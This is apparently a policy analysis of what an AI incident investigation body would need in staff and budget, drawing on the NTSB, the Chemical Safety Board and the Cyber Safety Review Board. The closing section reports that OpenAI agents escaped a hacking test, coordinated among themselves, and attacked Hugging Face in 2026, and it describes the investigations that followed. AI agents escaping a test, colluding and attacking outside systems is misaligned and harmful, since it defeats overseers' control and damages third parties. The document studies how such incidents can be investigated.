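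An AI investigation body would face some of the same problems. In the Alaska Airlines case, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten its recording before investigators could get it, and a developer's servers may overwrite logs in the same way. The NTSB normally keeps protected recordings on servers with no network connection, and it built its own viewer so that authorised staff can work with them remotely. A body that held users' conversations or a developer's confidential files would need something similar.

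The performance division reconstructs what a vehicle did and tests explanations against the physics. After the Nevada air-ambulance crash, its engineers worked out the engine's speed from the sound on a surveillance camera recording. They also found errors in the aircraft's recorded data by comparing it with the position signals the plane had broadcast. Investigators could check an AI agent's log in the same way, by comparing it with the records of the server that received its requests.

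An AI investigation body's costs would differ most from the NTSB's in simulation. Engineers can calculate an aircraft's path with known equations on ordinary computers, and the same inputs give the same answer each time. Replaying an AI incident can take hundreds of runs of a large model, and the NTSB's budget has no comparable item. The whole agency spent $4.2 million on equipment in fiscal 2025, so a body that copied its ratio of equipment to staff would have too little computing power.

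Interpretability tools are a loose counterpart to the NTSB's materials laboratory. After a landing gear collapsed in California in 2023, NTSB metallurgists identified fatigue in a fractured pin and traced it to grinding that had damaged the metal. Interpretability tools were less dependable when Ortega assessed them, so an AI body should not expect them to settle cases as often as metallurgists do.

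The NTSB's human performance specialists, who work in the aviation office, might be more useful to an AI body than the agency's materials laboratory. They examine training, procedures, fatigue and how managers influence their staff. If Chilson is right that human decisions led to the 2026 incidents, the specialists' skills would transfer almost unchanged.

### Money without enough people

The NTSB had 445 employees at its peak in fiscal 2024 and 416 on 30 September 2025. These are counts of people on a given day, unlike FTEs, which fell from 432 to 421. During fiscal 2025, 34 people joined and 58 left. The agency attributes the decline to retirements, other departures and the federal hiring freeze that began in 2025. The administration exempted public safety positions from the freeze, but staffing had not recovered by the end of the fiscal year.

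The NTSB employed fewer people than Congress wanted in fiscal 2025, but a shortage of money was not the cause. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (May 2025) planned for 445 FTEs and $104.4 million in pay and benefits in fiscal 2025. The agency spent $5.6 million less than planned on pay and benefits, $3.9 million more on outside contracts and $1.1 million more on equipment, so it used nearly all of its $145 million appropriation.

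The shortage could get worse. In the NTSB's *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report*, chairwoman Jennifer Homendy writes that about 25% of employees could retire within a year and about 40% within five. She warns that the workforce could fall well below 400. Many of the agency's experts have served for a long time and are near the end of their careers. Recruitment is difficult because the agency needs people with specific technical expertise and work experience.

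The NTSB has had roughly 400 staff since the late 1990s, while its funding rose from $56.8 million in fiscal 2000 to $145 million in fiscal 2025. That is 3.8% a year, not much more than an employer needs to keep the same number of people as salaries, health insurance and rents rise. Air traffic and the complexity of aircraft both increased a great deal over the same period, so an AI body that starts small may not grow with its industry either.

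The NTSB does not say how many AI specialists it lacks, but it reports that automation, AI and data analytics in transport have created new investigative challenges, and that it must keep investing in staff, tools and training to understand them. Its chief data scientist is also its chief AI officer, responsible for applying machine learning to investigations and for monitoring the agency's own performance. The research division has statisticians and data analysts, but the agency lists its core expertise as branches of engineering, chemistry, metallurgy and human performance. If the existing NTSB were assigned AI incidents, it would have to recruit a technical team almost from scratch.

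### The fiscal 2027 request

The president asked Congress for $187 million for the NTSB for fiscal 2027. Of this, $145 million would fund normal operations with 445 FTEs. That amount is the same as in fiscal 2025 and $6 million below the authorized level. The other $42 million is a one-time payment for moving the headquarters, including the laboratories and hearing room, when the current leases are replaced. Design and construction account for $30.4 million of it. The NTSB says that without the $42 million it would have to cut safety staff significantly.

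The move would cost about $93,000 for each of the agency's 450 positions. A new AI body would face a similar expense at the start, when it would have no spare budget to cover it, and would probably need secure rooms for developers' confidential material. Placing it inside an existing agency, as Luttrell and Torres propose, would avoid some of this expense.

Congress has recently given the NTSB slightly less than requested. The NTSB asked for $145 million for fiscal 2024 and received $140 million. The next year the president requested $150 million and Congress provided $145 million. The agency's April 2026 request also lists $145 million for fiscal 2026, the annual rate under a temporary funding law. Congress did enact full-year transport funding for fiscal 2026, and the House tables in *The Fiscal Year 2027 U.S. Department of Transportation Budget* (2026) list the enacted sums for that department.

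Funding for fiscal 2027 was still unsettled in mid-November. Kilcarr (2026), in *House Appropriations Approves FY 2027 THUD Bill*, reports that the House committee approved its version in June by 34 votes to 27. The Senate committee's version, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Transportation, and Housing and Urban Development* (2026), was a draft dated 16 November, more than six weeks into the fiscal year it would fund. An established agency can usually keep spending at the previous year's rate during such a delay. A new board would have no previous rate to continue, so a late appropriation could leave it legally in existence but unable to hire.

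### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI investigation body would have far fewer cases than the NTSB, perhaps a tenth as many or less. The NTSB's recorder laboratory stays busy because it receives hundreds of devices a year, and its engineers move from a helicopter to a cargo ship as needed. An AI body with three major cases would sometimes have too little work for its specialists and at other times too few specialists. It could fill quiet months with research on methods, which the field needs, or share staff with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Its cost per case would still be much higher than the NTSB's, but that would be a poor measure of its efficiency.

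An AI body would also have no crash sites to visit, but this would save little, because travel was only 2% of the NTSB's spending. It would save more on duties that Congress has added to the NTSB over the years, such as hearing appeals from pilots who lose their licences and helping bereaved families. An AI body would need few people for either, at least while AI incidents mostly involve computer systems.

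The NTSB's reputation is harder to value in dollars. The agency cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but it reports acceptable responses, by its own classification, to 82% of the more than 15,600 it has issued. It credits its reputation for objectivity and thoroughness for the many safety features that began as its recommendations. In fiscal 2025 its staff reviewed 121 responses and followed up 138 times by email or phone with recipients who had not replied. At the end of the year, 1,143 recommendations were still open. A new body could not count on AI companies to take its advice as seriously, so it would probably need to spend a larger share of its budget on publishing its evidence and following up on its recommendations.

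The NTSB spent its first seven years inside the Department of Transportation, until Congress made it independent in 1974. A board inside CISA could become independent in the same way.

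## The Chemical Safety Board's record as a small specialist agency

An AI investigation body that handled a few major cases a year would be closer in size to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) than to the NTSB. The CSB investigates fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants and makes recommendations, but it cannot regulate or fine anyone. Congress modelled it on the NTSB. In September 2025 it had 42 staff, and its staff and budget were each about a tenth the size of the NTSB's.

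Congress created the CSB in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, but the board did not begin work until January 1998, according to *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026), by the Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General, which also oversees the CSB. The CSB's list of its yearly appropriations starts with $6.5 million for fiscal 1999. An AI board created in 2027 would open in 2034 if it took as long to start.

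### What $14 million a year buys

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) received $11 million a year from fiscal 2015 to 2018 and $12 million a year from 2019 to 2021. Since fiscal 2000 its appropriation has grown by about 2.4% a year, compared with 3.8% for the NTSB. Most of the figures below come from the CSB's *FY 2025 Budget Request* and its *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026). The report counts for 2021 and 2022 come from Insurance Journal (2022) and cover calendar years.

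| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Spent | People at year end | Final reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $12.0 million | $10.0 million | 29 | 3 |
| 2022 | $13.4 million | $11.7 million | 30 | 3 by early September |
| 2023 | $14.4 million | $12.1 million | 39 | 10 |
| 2024 | $14.4 million | $14.8 million | 52 planned | 6 |
| 2025 | $14.4 million | $14.1 million | 42 | 4 |

The CSB's 2025 spending was about $336,000 per person, based on 42 people, or $321,000 if the 42 excludes the two board members. These figures use headcount rather than FTEs, but they are close to the NTSB's $342,000. For fiscal 2025 the CSB had asked for $17.4 million and 58 FTEs, or $300,000 per FTE, including $218,000 in pay and benefits.

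The CSB buys services from larger agencies, which spares it much of the higher overhead cost per person that a very small agency might otherwise have. Its 2025 request included $755,000 for the Treasury to handle finance, travel and procurement, and $250,000 for the Interior Department to run payroll and personnel. The Coast Guard's national response centre passes on notices of chemical accidents, so the CSB doesn't need its own desk to receive them. The CSB also requested $791,000 for outside experts and testing, and only $101,000 for equipment. An AI body could buy most of the same services.

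The CSB can't save much by hiring junior staff. In September 2023, 25 of its 39 people were in the top two grades of the General Schedule.

Cost per report is harder to estimate. Spending divided by reports comes to $1.2 million in fiscal 2023 and $3.5 million in fiscal 2025. The first figure is too low, because staff had already done years of work on the cases they finished in 2023. The second is probably too high, because in 2025 they also opened six new cases and had eight unfinished at the end of the year. The average over the three years from 2023 to 2025 is about $2 million. A range of $2 million to $3.5 million per major investigation, including the whole agency's overheads, is much more useful than the range of $82,000 to $8 million that the NTSB's totals allow. It does not include the cost of the computing power that an AI body would also need.

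For this money the CSB works fairly quickly. Its four reports in fiscal 2025 took between 365 and 465 days from the first deployment. After an explosion killed two workers at a U.S. Steel plant in Pennsylvania, the CSB published its report exactly a year later (Raby, 2026, *Federal safety agency issues final report into 2025 blast that killed 2*).

The board can investigate only a small share of the accidents reported to it, though. Companies reported 120 serious accidents in fiscal 2025, and the board sent investigators to six new cases. That year it also published short summaries of 81 accidents it had lacked the resources to visit. Together, those accidents killed 14 people and caused more than $3.5 billion in damage. An AI body would need a similarly cheap way to record the incidents it did not investigate.

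### What a few departures do

By September 2021 the CSB was down to 29 people. *Top Management Challenges* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2022) listed critical vacancies and attrition among the board's problems, along with empty board seats and weak cybersecurity. Several important staff posts had been empty for more than a year, according to a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

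The CSB is so small that losing a few people makes a large difference. It kept 85% of its staff in fiscal 2021 and 91% in fiscal 2025. With a staff of about 30, 85% retention means losing four or five people a year. In fiscal 2025, hiring an investigator took 161 days from application to first day, and hiring a trainee engineer took 238. New investigators then need training, so a case can lose most of a year of one person's work with each departure. The 2025 federal hiring freeze made the problem worse.

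More money doesn't fix the problem quickly. Between fiscal 2021 and 2023, the CSB spent about $6 million less than Congress had given it. Some bills arrived later, but at the end of fiscal 2025 its accounts still held $4.3 million in expired funds that it could not commit to anything new. Late budgets contribute, because an agency that gets its full-year money months into the year has little time left to hire. The CSB also depends on other agencies for hiring and some contracts, which can be slow. In its 2025 request, it asked Congress for money that would last two years, which would also be sensible for an AI body.

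Several jobs at the CSB are each done by one person. In September 2025 the posts of general counsel, chief information officer and director of human resources were filled only by acting officials, and the agency was short of two investigators and a lawyer. The inspector general has rated its information security at level 2, where level 4 counts as effective, and warned that the chief information officer vacancy could slow improvement. The CSB thinks it deserved level 3. Weak security is already a problem at an agency that holds records from chemical plants, and an AI body with the same rating would struggle to persuade a developer or a judge that it could safely hold confidential logs, let alone model weights.

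The drafting of the law also caused a problem. The CSB began renting offices in Washington in 1998. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, later concluded that the CSB needed explicit permission from Congress to lease space in the capital, which a sentence in the founding statute would have provided.

### A backlog that better management cleared

The CSB finished only one investigation in 2020. When its chair, Katherine Lemos, resigned in July 2022, it had 17 open cases, some dating back to 2016. The inspector general blamed leadership disputes and poor internal reviews as well as vacancies. Lemos left amid criticism of her spending and disputes with other board members, according to Insurance Journal.

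The new leadership issued all 17 reports by the end of December 2023. The staff grew only from 30 to 39 during most of that time, but the CSB finished several times as many reports as before, so understaffing can't explain most of the backlog. The board's account of its success is flattering, and it succeeded partly by starting few new cases. Its request for fiscal 2025 listed only two open investigations. Still, a body of 30 people could evidently finish far more than one report a year.

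As early as 2018, the inspector general found that the chair lacked the authority to hold other members to account, as the magazine Safety+Health reported in *OIG report highlights 'management challenges' at CSB*. Multi-member boards spread power deliberately, and a small board has few people who can contain a dispute. Markey's bill, which proposes a board of five members from different parties, would need a clear rule about who runs the staff.

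### Empty seats

The law gives the CSB five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, but it has operated for years with fewer. Lemos was the only member from May 2020, when the only other member left (Safety+Health, *EPA OIG report examines short-staffed Chemical Safety Board’s management challenges*), until early 2022. The board had three members for most of fiscal 2025 and two from July 2025.

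A quorum is three members, or all sitting members if there are fewer than three. With two members, a split vote blocks any action. A lone member can approve the budget but not investigation reports or safety recommendations, according to the inspector general. But the CSB completed three investigations in 2021, when Lemos was the only member, so the rule or its interpretation has presumably become stricter since. Both current members' terms expire in February 2027, according to *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board’s effectiveness* in Safety+Health. Without new members, investigators could keep working but would have nobody to approve their reports.

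The CSB replies that vacancies have not stopped it from doing its job, and its output since 2022 supports this. It did better with two or three members than with one chair in constant conflict. Vacancies do more to make the board fragile than to slow its work. More staff would not help, because the cause is political. A president who dislikes a board can decline to nominate anyone. An AI board could reduce this risk if its law let members stay until their successors arrive, or let the senior investigator publish reports when the board has no quorum.

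### The attempts to close it

President Trump has proposed ending the CSB's funding in all six of his budget requests since 2017, by Safety+Health's count, most recently for fiscal 2026 and 2027. Under the fiscal 2026 plan, the CSB would have begun closing before that year started and, according to Mondaq, paid for the closure from an $844,145 emergency fund. Congress created the fund in 2004 to keep unusually expensive investigations from running out of money.

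The administration justified the 2026 proposal mainly by saying that the CSB duplicates the work of the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, and that the board produces "unprompted studies" and recommends policies it cannot enforce. The Spokesman-Review found this language in the CSB's own budget request, which was for $0. The CSB is legally independent, but evidently this did not allow it to request funding. The CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* again proposes $0, this time to "streamline functions across government".

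Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, makes the usual argument for a separate board in WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). OSHA and the EPA mainly check whether a company broke existing rules, while the CSB can look at fatigue, postponed maintenance, management changes and other causes that no rule covers. Congress created the board because it thought the existing agencies were not investigating major accidents adequately.

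The cases support Barab, though not uniformly. After the U.S. Steel explosion, OSHA issued ten citations and fined the company $118,214, partly because its written procedures for flushing a gas valve were inadequate. The CSB's report a year later recommended that the company develop written procedures for the same task, so the two findings overlap a good deal. An explosion at a Shell plant in 2025 is better evidence for a separate investigator. *CSB Finds Engineering, HMI Issues in Shell Furnace Explosion*, in Chemical Processing, reports that workers opened the wrong valves partly because a control screen showed three nearly identical ones, whose labels differed mainly in the last digit. Shell had relied on 11 safeguards that all depended on people following procedures. Nobody died or was seriously injured, so a regulator would have been under less pressure to explain the explosion.

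The complaint that the CSB cannot enforce its recommendations is weaker, because Congress designed it, like the NTSB, without that power. California based its refinery safety rules partly on the CSB's recommendations, according to the agency's *FY 2020 Budget Request*.

Investigators sometimes duplicate each other's work. The CSB had begun examining the 2023 explosion at a Pennsylvania chocolate factory when the NTSB decided that it had jurisdiction, and the CSB gave up the case. An AI investigation body could lose a case to the NTSB in the same way if an AI system contributed to a train or plane crash, unless the law governing the body set out how the two agencies would share the case.

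Congress has refused every closure request. For fiscal 2026, the House spending bill included $8.2 million for the board and the Senate bill $14.4 million. The final bill provided $14 million and passed by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. It became law on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year.

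The next round began the same way, with a House subcommittee proposing $8.2 million for fiscal 2027. On 26 May a tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. About a week later the full committee approved $14 million, as KIRO 7 reports in *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026). The accident probably helped, since a committee member represents Longview, but Congress had restored most of the money the year before without such an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026) confirms that the committee's bill would keep the CSB's funding unchanged. Over the summer each chamber passed a stopgap bill to hold agencies at their 2026 funding into December.

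The CSB came under pressure to shrink even after its budget was enacted. In fiscal 2025 the White House budget office released the board's money for the final quarter, about $2 million, on the understanding that the board would submit a plan to shrink within 30 days. The condition appears in the budget office's release of the funds, published by OpenOMB. The CSB lists staffing and uncertainty about its funding among its main difficulties.

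An AI investigation body would face the same arguments. Opponents could say that the Justice Department's task force, CISA and the Commerce Department's testing centre already do its work. It would also have fewer defenders in Congress, because chemical disasters kill a particular member's constituents, while the AI incidents of 2026 mostly involved computer systems that were not tied to any one place.

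### How small is too small

The CSB had 42 staff, including lawyers and a video team, and eight open cases in September 2025, or about five people per case. At that ratio, an AI body with three open cases would need 16 people, compared with the 40 to 51 estimated from Stein and colleagues' teams of 12. This suggests that teams of 12 may be too large, at least for cases that don't need round-the-clock testing.

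But 16 people would be too few, because departures could leave an AI body without skills it needs. Suppose it needs six: running model tests, examining a model's internal workings, recovering logs, securing evidence, understanding organisations and handling legal demands. If only one person has each skill and 15% of staff leave each year, the CSB's rate in 2021, the chance of losing at least one skill within a year is 1 − 0.85⁶, or 62%. With two people per skill the chance falls to 13%, and with three it falls to 2%.

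Three people for each of six skills makes 18 specialists. Investigators and engineers make up 62% of the NTSB's staff, and at the same share an agency with 18 specialists would have about 29 staff in total. That is a rough minimum, and 40 would be safer because departures tend to come in clusters, especially after disputes among leaders. The CSB's record fits this reasonably well. With 30 to 39 people it could clear old cases but started few new ones, and with about 42 it maintained a normal caseload.

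A board inside a larger agency could manage with fewer staff because it could borrow lawyers and security staff, but it would then depend on the host agency to lend them. For an independent agency, the $8.2 million that House appropriators twice proposed for the CSB would pay for about 25 people at the CSB's 2025 cost per person. Catherine Sandoval, a board member until July 2025, told reporters that a cut of that size would leave the CSB unable to do its work, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board Amid Longview Disaster*.

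## The Cyber Safety Review Board: a board without paid members or its own budget

The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) reviewed major hacking incidents from 2022 until January 2025. Its members kept their jobs and were not paid for the work, and a few CISA employees supported them. The $8.2 million that House appropriators proposed for the Chemical Safety Board is two and a half times what Congress provided for the CSRB. If a board like this can investigate AI incidents, an AI investigation body might not need 40 staff or anything close to $14 million a year.

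President Biden ordered the board's creation in Executive Order 14028 of May 2021, after Russian hackers had used software from the company SolarWinds to get into federal networks. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched the board in February 2022 under an older law that lets the secretary set up advisory committees. Congress gave the board money but never passed a law establishing it.

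### Who did the work and who paid

The board began with 15 members from government and industry, HSToday reported. Rob Silvers, a senior DHS official, chaired it, and Heather Adkins, a vice president for security engineering at Google, was his deputy. Two years later, seven members came from companies such as Google, Palo Alto Networks and Verizon, according to Herr (2024) in *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, his testimony to a Senate committee. Herr ran a cybersecurity programme at the Atlantic Council, a think tank.

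The Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber Safety Review Board Charter* (2023) allowed up to 20 standing members and reserved at least seven seats for federal bodies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency. Outside members had to disclose their finances and sign an agreement to serve without pay.

According to the charter, Congress had enacted $3.2 million to run the board, which covered seven full-time-equivalent staff, contractors and administrative expenses. The White House had asked for $8 million for fiscal 2023, but that sum also covered a separate cybersecurity committee and an office to manage advisory councils, according to Pub K Group.

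Tarah Wheeler, a cybersecurity specialist who has studied the NTSB as a model for investigating hacks, told the same Senate hearing in January 2024 that the members had no budget (*Written Testimony for The Cyber Safety Review Board*). This is true only in the sense that the board controlled no money, because CISA's director was responsible for funding and supporting it. She and Herr both counted five staff and asked for more, so two of the seven posts may have been empty.

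The CSRB cost $3.2 million for seven full-time equivalents (FTEs), or about $457,000 per FTE, a third more than the NTSB's cost per FTE. The total includes spending on contractors, and the FTE count leaves out the board members, who did part of the investigating.

The charter does not estimate the members' hours. If 15 members each gave one day a week, they would have supplied three FTEs, worth $1.2 million a year at the $400,000 per FTE in the 2024 proposal for a reporting office. Their employers paid for that time, so taxpayers still paid for the federal members. Leaving the members unpaid therefore probably saved about $1 million a year. The CSRB was cheap mainly because it employed so few people to investigate.

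### Three reports in three years

| Subject | Review began | Report | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log4j software flaw | February 2022 | July 2022 | 5 months |
| Lapsus$ hacking group | December 2022 | August 2023 | 8 months |
| Microsoft Exchange Online intrusion | August 2023 | March 2024 | 7 months |
| Salt Typhoon telecoms intrusion | Late 2024 | None | Dismissal ended it in January 2025 |

Log4j is a free software library used in a huge number of other programs. In late 2021, researchers found a flaw in it that gave attackers an easy way in. The board reported that the damage had been smaller than many people feared, but predicted that the flaw would be around for a long time. It made 19 recommendations, according to FCW's *Cyber Safety Review Board staffs up* (2022). The security company Cloudflare still listed Log4j among attackers' top targets in December 2023, according to CISA's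 *Cyber Safety Review Board*, an official set of questions and answers.

Lapsus$ was an extortion group that got into large companies with simple tactics such as SIM swapping, in which a criminal takes over a victim's phone number. In November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules against SIM swapping, and its chairwoman said the agency was acting on the board's recommendation. Other effects are harder to attribute to the board. Herr notes that the government gave open-source software more support after the Log4j report, but he thinks the incidents themselves may have prompted this.

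The third review had the clearest effect. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, and stole tens of thousands of emails from the accounts of senior US officials. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and it criticised the company's security culture. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then directed all employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority.

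Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, treats the directive as proof of the board's worth. Greene led the White House team that drafted the executive order and later sat on the board, so he has a stake in its reputation. The directive also does not show that engineers changed how they work. Still, very few government reports get a public response from the head of a company that size.

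The CSRB also worked quickly, completing its reviews in five to eight months. The Chemical Safety Board's four reports in fiscal 2025 took at least a year, and the NTSB's major investigations often take two. The CSRB's work was lighter because it relied heavily on interviews and what companies chose to share. The board could not compel anyone to take part, but about 100 companies and other organisations did so in its first two reviews.

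The board's reports were not especially cheap, though. If CISA spent $3.2 million in each of the three years the board existed, each of the three finished reports cost $3.2 million. The Chemical Safety Board spends between $2 million and $3.5 million per major investigation, including site visits and equipment testing. The CSRB figure may be too high, because spending may have been lower in the first year and some of the money went on the unfinished review. But it leaves out the members' time, so there is little evidence that relying on volunteers made the reports cheaper.

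### What spare-time members could not do

Wheeler's main complaint was that the board's reviews lacked depth. Its members were all senior executives in government or industry with demanding jobs, and she thought the board had chosen uncontroversial subjects whose fixes everyone already knew. She compared this to the NTSB explaining a crash by saying that the pilot flew into the ground, then advising other pilots not to. The board's Microsoft report, which came out two months after her testimony, was controversial, so her complaint about subjects is now weaker, but her complaint about the members' limited time still holds.

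The board reviewed its cases one at a time. Herr wanted a larger staff partly so that it could run more than one review at once, as the NTSB does. An AI investigation body would also need to do this, because two major cases a year would mean an average of 1.2 open cases, even at the CSRB's pace of seven months each.

The CSRB never reviewed SolarWinds, the incident that led to its creation. Herr guesses that this was because a review might have embarrassed the government, or because it might have been impractical without a subpoena. The members had no right to insist on a review, because only the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could give the board a case.

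The charter also allowed the board to include non-public information in a public report only with the written consent of whoever controlled it. In an AI case, the developer would control nearly all the important evidence, so a similar rule would let it keep the most awkward facts out of the report. The NTSB, by contrast, routinely publishes its evidence.

For AI, the biggest difficulty with a board like this is the analysis. Busy executives can question engineers, read internal documents and judge whether a company's account is plausible, but they cannot rebuild an agent's environment and study several hundred runs of a model in their spare time. The CSRB had only five to seven staff, who spent some of their time scheduling meetings, checking minutes and handling ethics disclosures, so they could not have done this work either.

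The CSRB's record therefore supports using part-time members to question witnesses and approve reports, but only if paid investigators do the technical work.

### How a memo ended the board

In January 2025, just after President Trump's inauguration, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed the members of several of the department's advisory committees, including the CSRB. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes his memo, in which he justified the decision as part of "eliminating the misuse of resources". The board was reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telecoms companies, and never finished the review.

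The dismissal required no vote in Congress because the CSRB rested on an executive order and a charter that the secretary could end at any time. Congress could keep the Chemical Safety Board open against the president's wishes because a law created that board and Congress funds it each year. A year before the dismissal, DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) argued that only a body insulated from market pressures and changes of government could take the long-term view that such investigations require.

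The same purge ended another unpaid panel, the AI Safety and Security Board, which DHS had set up in 2024 to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure. Its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The board did not investigate incidents, so it is weak evidence about how an investigation body would perform, but its end shows how easily a government can discard a board of volunteers, even prominent ones.

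Senators asked the department to restore the CSRB. The administration left the executive order in force while repealing others on cybersecurity, so a new secretary could revive the board without legislation. Greene reported that nobody had appointed new members as of September 2025. The charter was due to lapse that month unless the department renewed it.

By late 2026, lawmakers were trying to build replacements. The ROOT CAUSE Act, proposed in November, would create a board inside CISA (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). That board would depend on an agency weakened by the loss of about 1,000 workers. House Democrats want CISA to assess whether it still has the people it needs (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*).

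Greene gives another reason to be wary of CISA as a host. While companies were responding to Salt Typhoon in late 2024, some worried that CISA would pass what they told its incident responders to the board. Greene, then a senior CISA official, spent weeks assuring them that it would not. Companies were more willing to share sensitive details with law enforcement and intelligence agencies than with CISA, whose only job is defence. He now thinks putting the board under CISA was perhaps the biggest mistake in its design, and he suggests moving its staff to the Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House. That would solve the CISA problem but put the staff even closer to the president.

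### Proposals for a better-staffed board

DHS's own 2023 draft law to reform the board would have changed its staffing very little. Outside members would have remained unpaid, apart from travel expenses and cover for work injuries. The secretary would have had to assign permanent staff to the board, but the draft does not specify how many or set a sum of money. Other agencies could also have lent people, with or without repayment.

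The draft went further on the board's powers. It would have let the chair issue a subpoena after a voluntary request had failed. Only federal members could have voted on it, and two-thirds of those voting would have had to agree. The subpoenas could not have reached government agencies, so a review of SolarWinds would still have depended on voluntary cooperation from the hacked agencies. The draft would also have let the board use an existing law that allows government bodies to tell online service providers to preserve records. That power would be very useful to an AI investigation body, because a preservation request costs almost nothing and logs can disappear within weeks.

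Wheeler wanted a full-time, independent board with technical staff able to work alongside the organisations that hackers had attacked. Herr argued that full-time members would be more independent because they have no other employer to protect, but that senior people may refuse to give up their jobs and those who accept will gradually lose touch with the technology. As a compromise, he proposed that half the members be full time and half part time, with equal votes, and that the president appoint a full-time chair who could break ties. He thought the full-time half would always provide enough independent votes to take on a controversial case.

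Under Herr's compromise, a board that kept 20 seats would have ten full-time members. At the NTSB's average pay and benefits of about $235,000, they would cost $2.35 million a year, nearly three-quarters of the CSRB's budget. Five full-time members, as on the NTSB, would cost half as much. An AI board that wanted both kinds of member could have three of each for about $700,000 a year, which would leave more money for investigators.

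Part-time members also need replacements when a case involves their employers. Greene proposes letting the board add temporary voting members for a single review, to replace members who have to stand aside and to bring in expertise on a particular technology. This would be useful for AI, since someone who understands how developers train models may know little about the hospital or power grid where an agent caused trouble.

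A law establishing the CSRB, with fixed terms for its members and its own appropriation, would have protected the board much better in January 2025 than paying its members. Salaries would not have saved it, because the secretary could have dismissed salaried members of an advisory committee too. Such a law would have cost little, but a president could still have left the seats empty, as the Chemical Safety Board's experience shows.

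### What the staff do between reviews

When a review ends, volunteer members go back to their jobs and cost the government nothing, but the support staff have no other job to return to. Greene points out that few organisations can let a high-performing team sit idle for an unknown length of time.

The CSRB had no open review from July to December 2022 or from March 2024 until late that year, about a third of its existence in total. Silvers told FCW that the board was using its first "off-season" to hire permanent staff and refine its procedures. Such work can fill one gap between reviews, but a board that relied on it in every gap would eventually have none left to do.

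Idle time can also distort the choice of cases, because a board with nothing to do looks wasteful and its leaders are tempted to find a subject. Greene thinks the board should accept quiet periods and wait for an incident it is unusually well placed to explain. By his standard, the board should not have reviewed Lapsus$, because the security industry already knew the group well and the government had no special insight to add. Wheeler thought the board should produce more reports per year. Both could be right if the staff had useful work that did not depend on opening a major review.

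Greene's model is the NTSB, whose staff track recommendations, analyse accident trends and give safety training between major cases. The CSRB's charter gave its staff none of these duties. Herr wanted the law to require the board to track its recommendations and publish regular reports on the links between its cases and on why people had not adopted its advice. His example was Microsoft's systems for managing user identities, which attackers had abused in the SolarWinds campaign. The Lapsus$ and Exchange Online reviews dealt with similar technology, and a permanent team would have been well placed to study the connection.

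An AI investigation body would probably have less idle time than the CSRB. With around 90 incidents disclosed a year, its staff could spend quiet months reading reports, asking companies follow-up questions and rerunning a few smaller incidents to keep their methods in working order. These reruns would also show whether a company's fix still worked in its newer models. The CSRB's rules would not have allowed this work, because the board existed only to carry out the reviews that senior officials assigned. An AI body's law should therefore let its staff open small inquiries on their own authority.

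Specialists are the hardest staff to keep through a quiet period, because a machine-learning researcher with little to do will quickly get other offers. If the body lends them to the Commerce Department's testing centre, the agreement should require their return when a major case opens. Computing power is easier to manage. If the body rents it by the hour instead of buying machines, it pays very little between cases, but it needs a contract that guarantees capacity at short notice and a reserve fund to pay for sudden increases in use.

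## What the AI investigations of 2026 required

Specialists investigating a major AI case have a large amount of evidence to review. The fullest public record of such an investigation concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had escaped from a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

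On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page outside analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Neither document gives a full count of the hours spent on it, but together they show fairly well which people, records and machines an AI investigation needs.

### Who did the work

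OpenAI says teams across the company responded, with help from outside lawyers and from experts including the security firm CrowdStrike, but it gives no headcount. It also says it searched millions of past model runs for similar behaviour, which would be far too many for people to read.

The outside team of Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and interviewed nine of the company's researchers (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. That is half of what the Chemical Safety Board requested for all its outside experts and testing in fiscal 2025. The team used the models almost entirely for reading and sorting records.

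Three people spent six days on site, which is 18 person-days, or a little under one person-month. The team also wrote and revised drafts between visits. If all three had worked on nothing else from 29 July until publication, the total would be just under three person-months. These figures exclude the time of the OpenAI staff who assembled the data, answered questions and reviewed drafts.

Three person-months covered only part of an investigation. The team agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and what reasoning they wrote down. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledges an investigation covering root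 causes could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted a neutral investigator to have the same access as the NTSB.

### Making sure the evidence was complete

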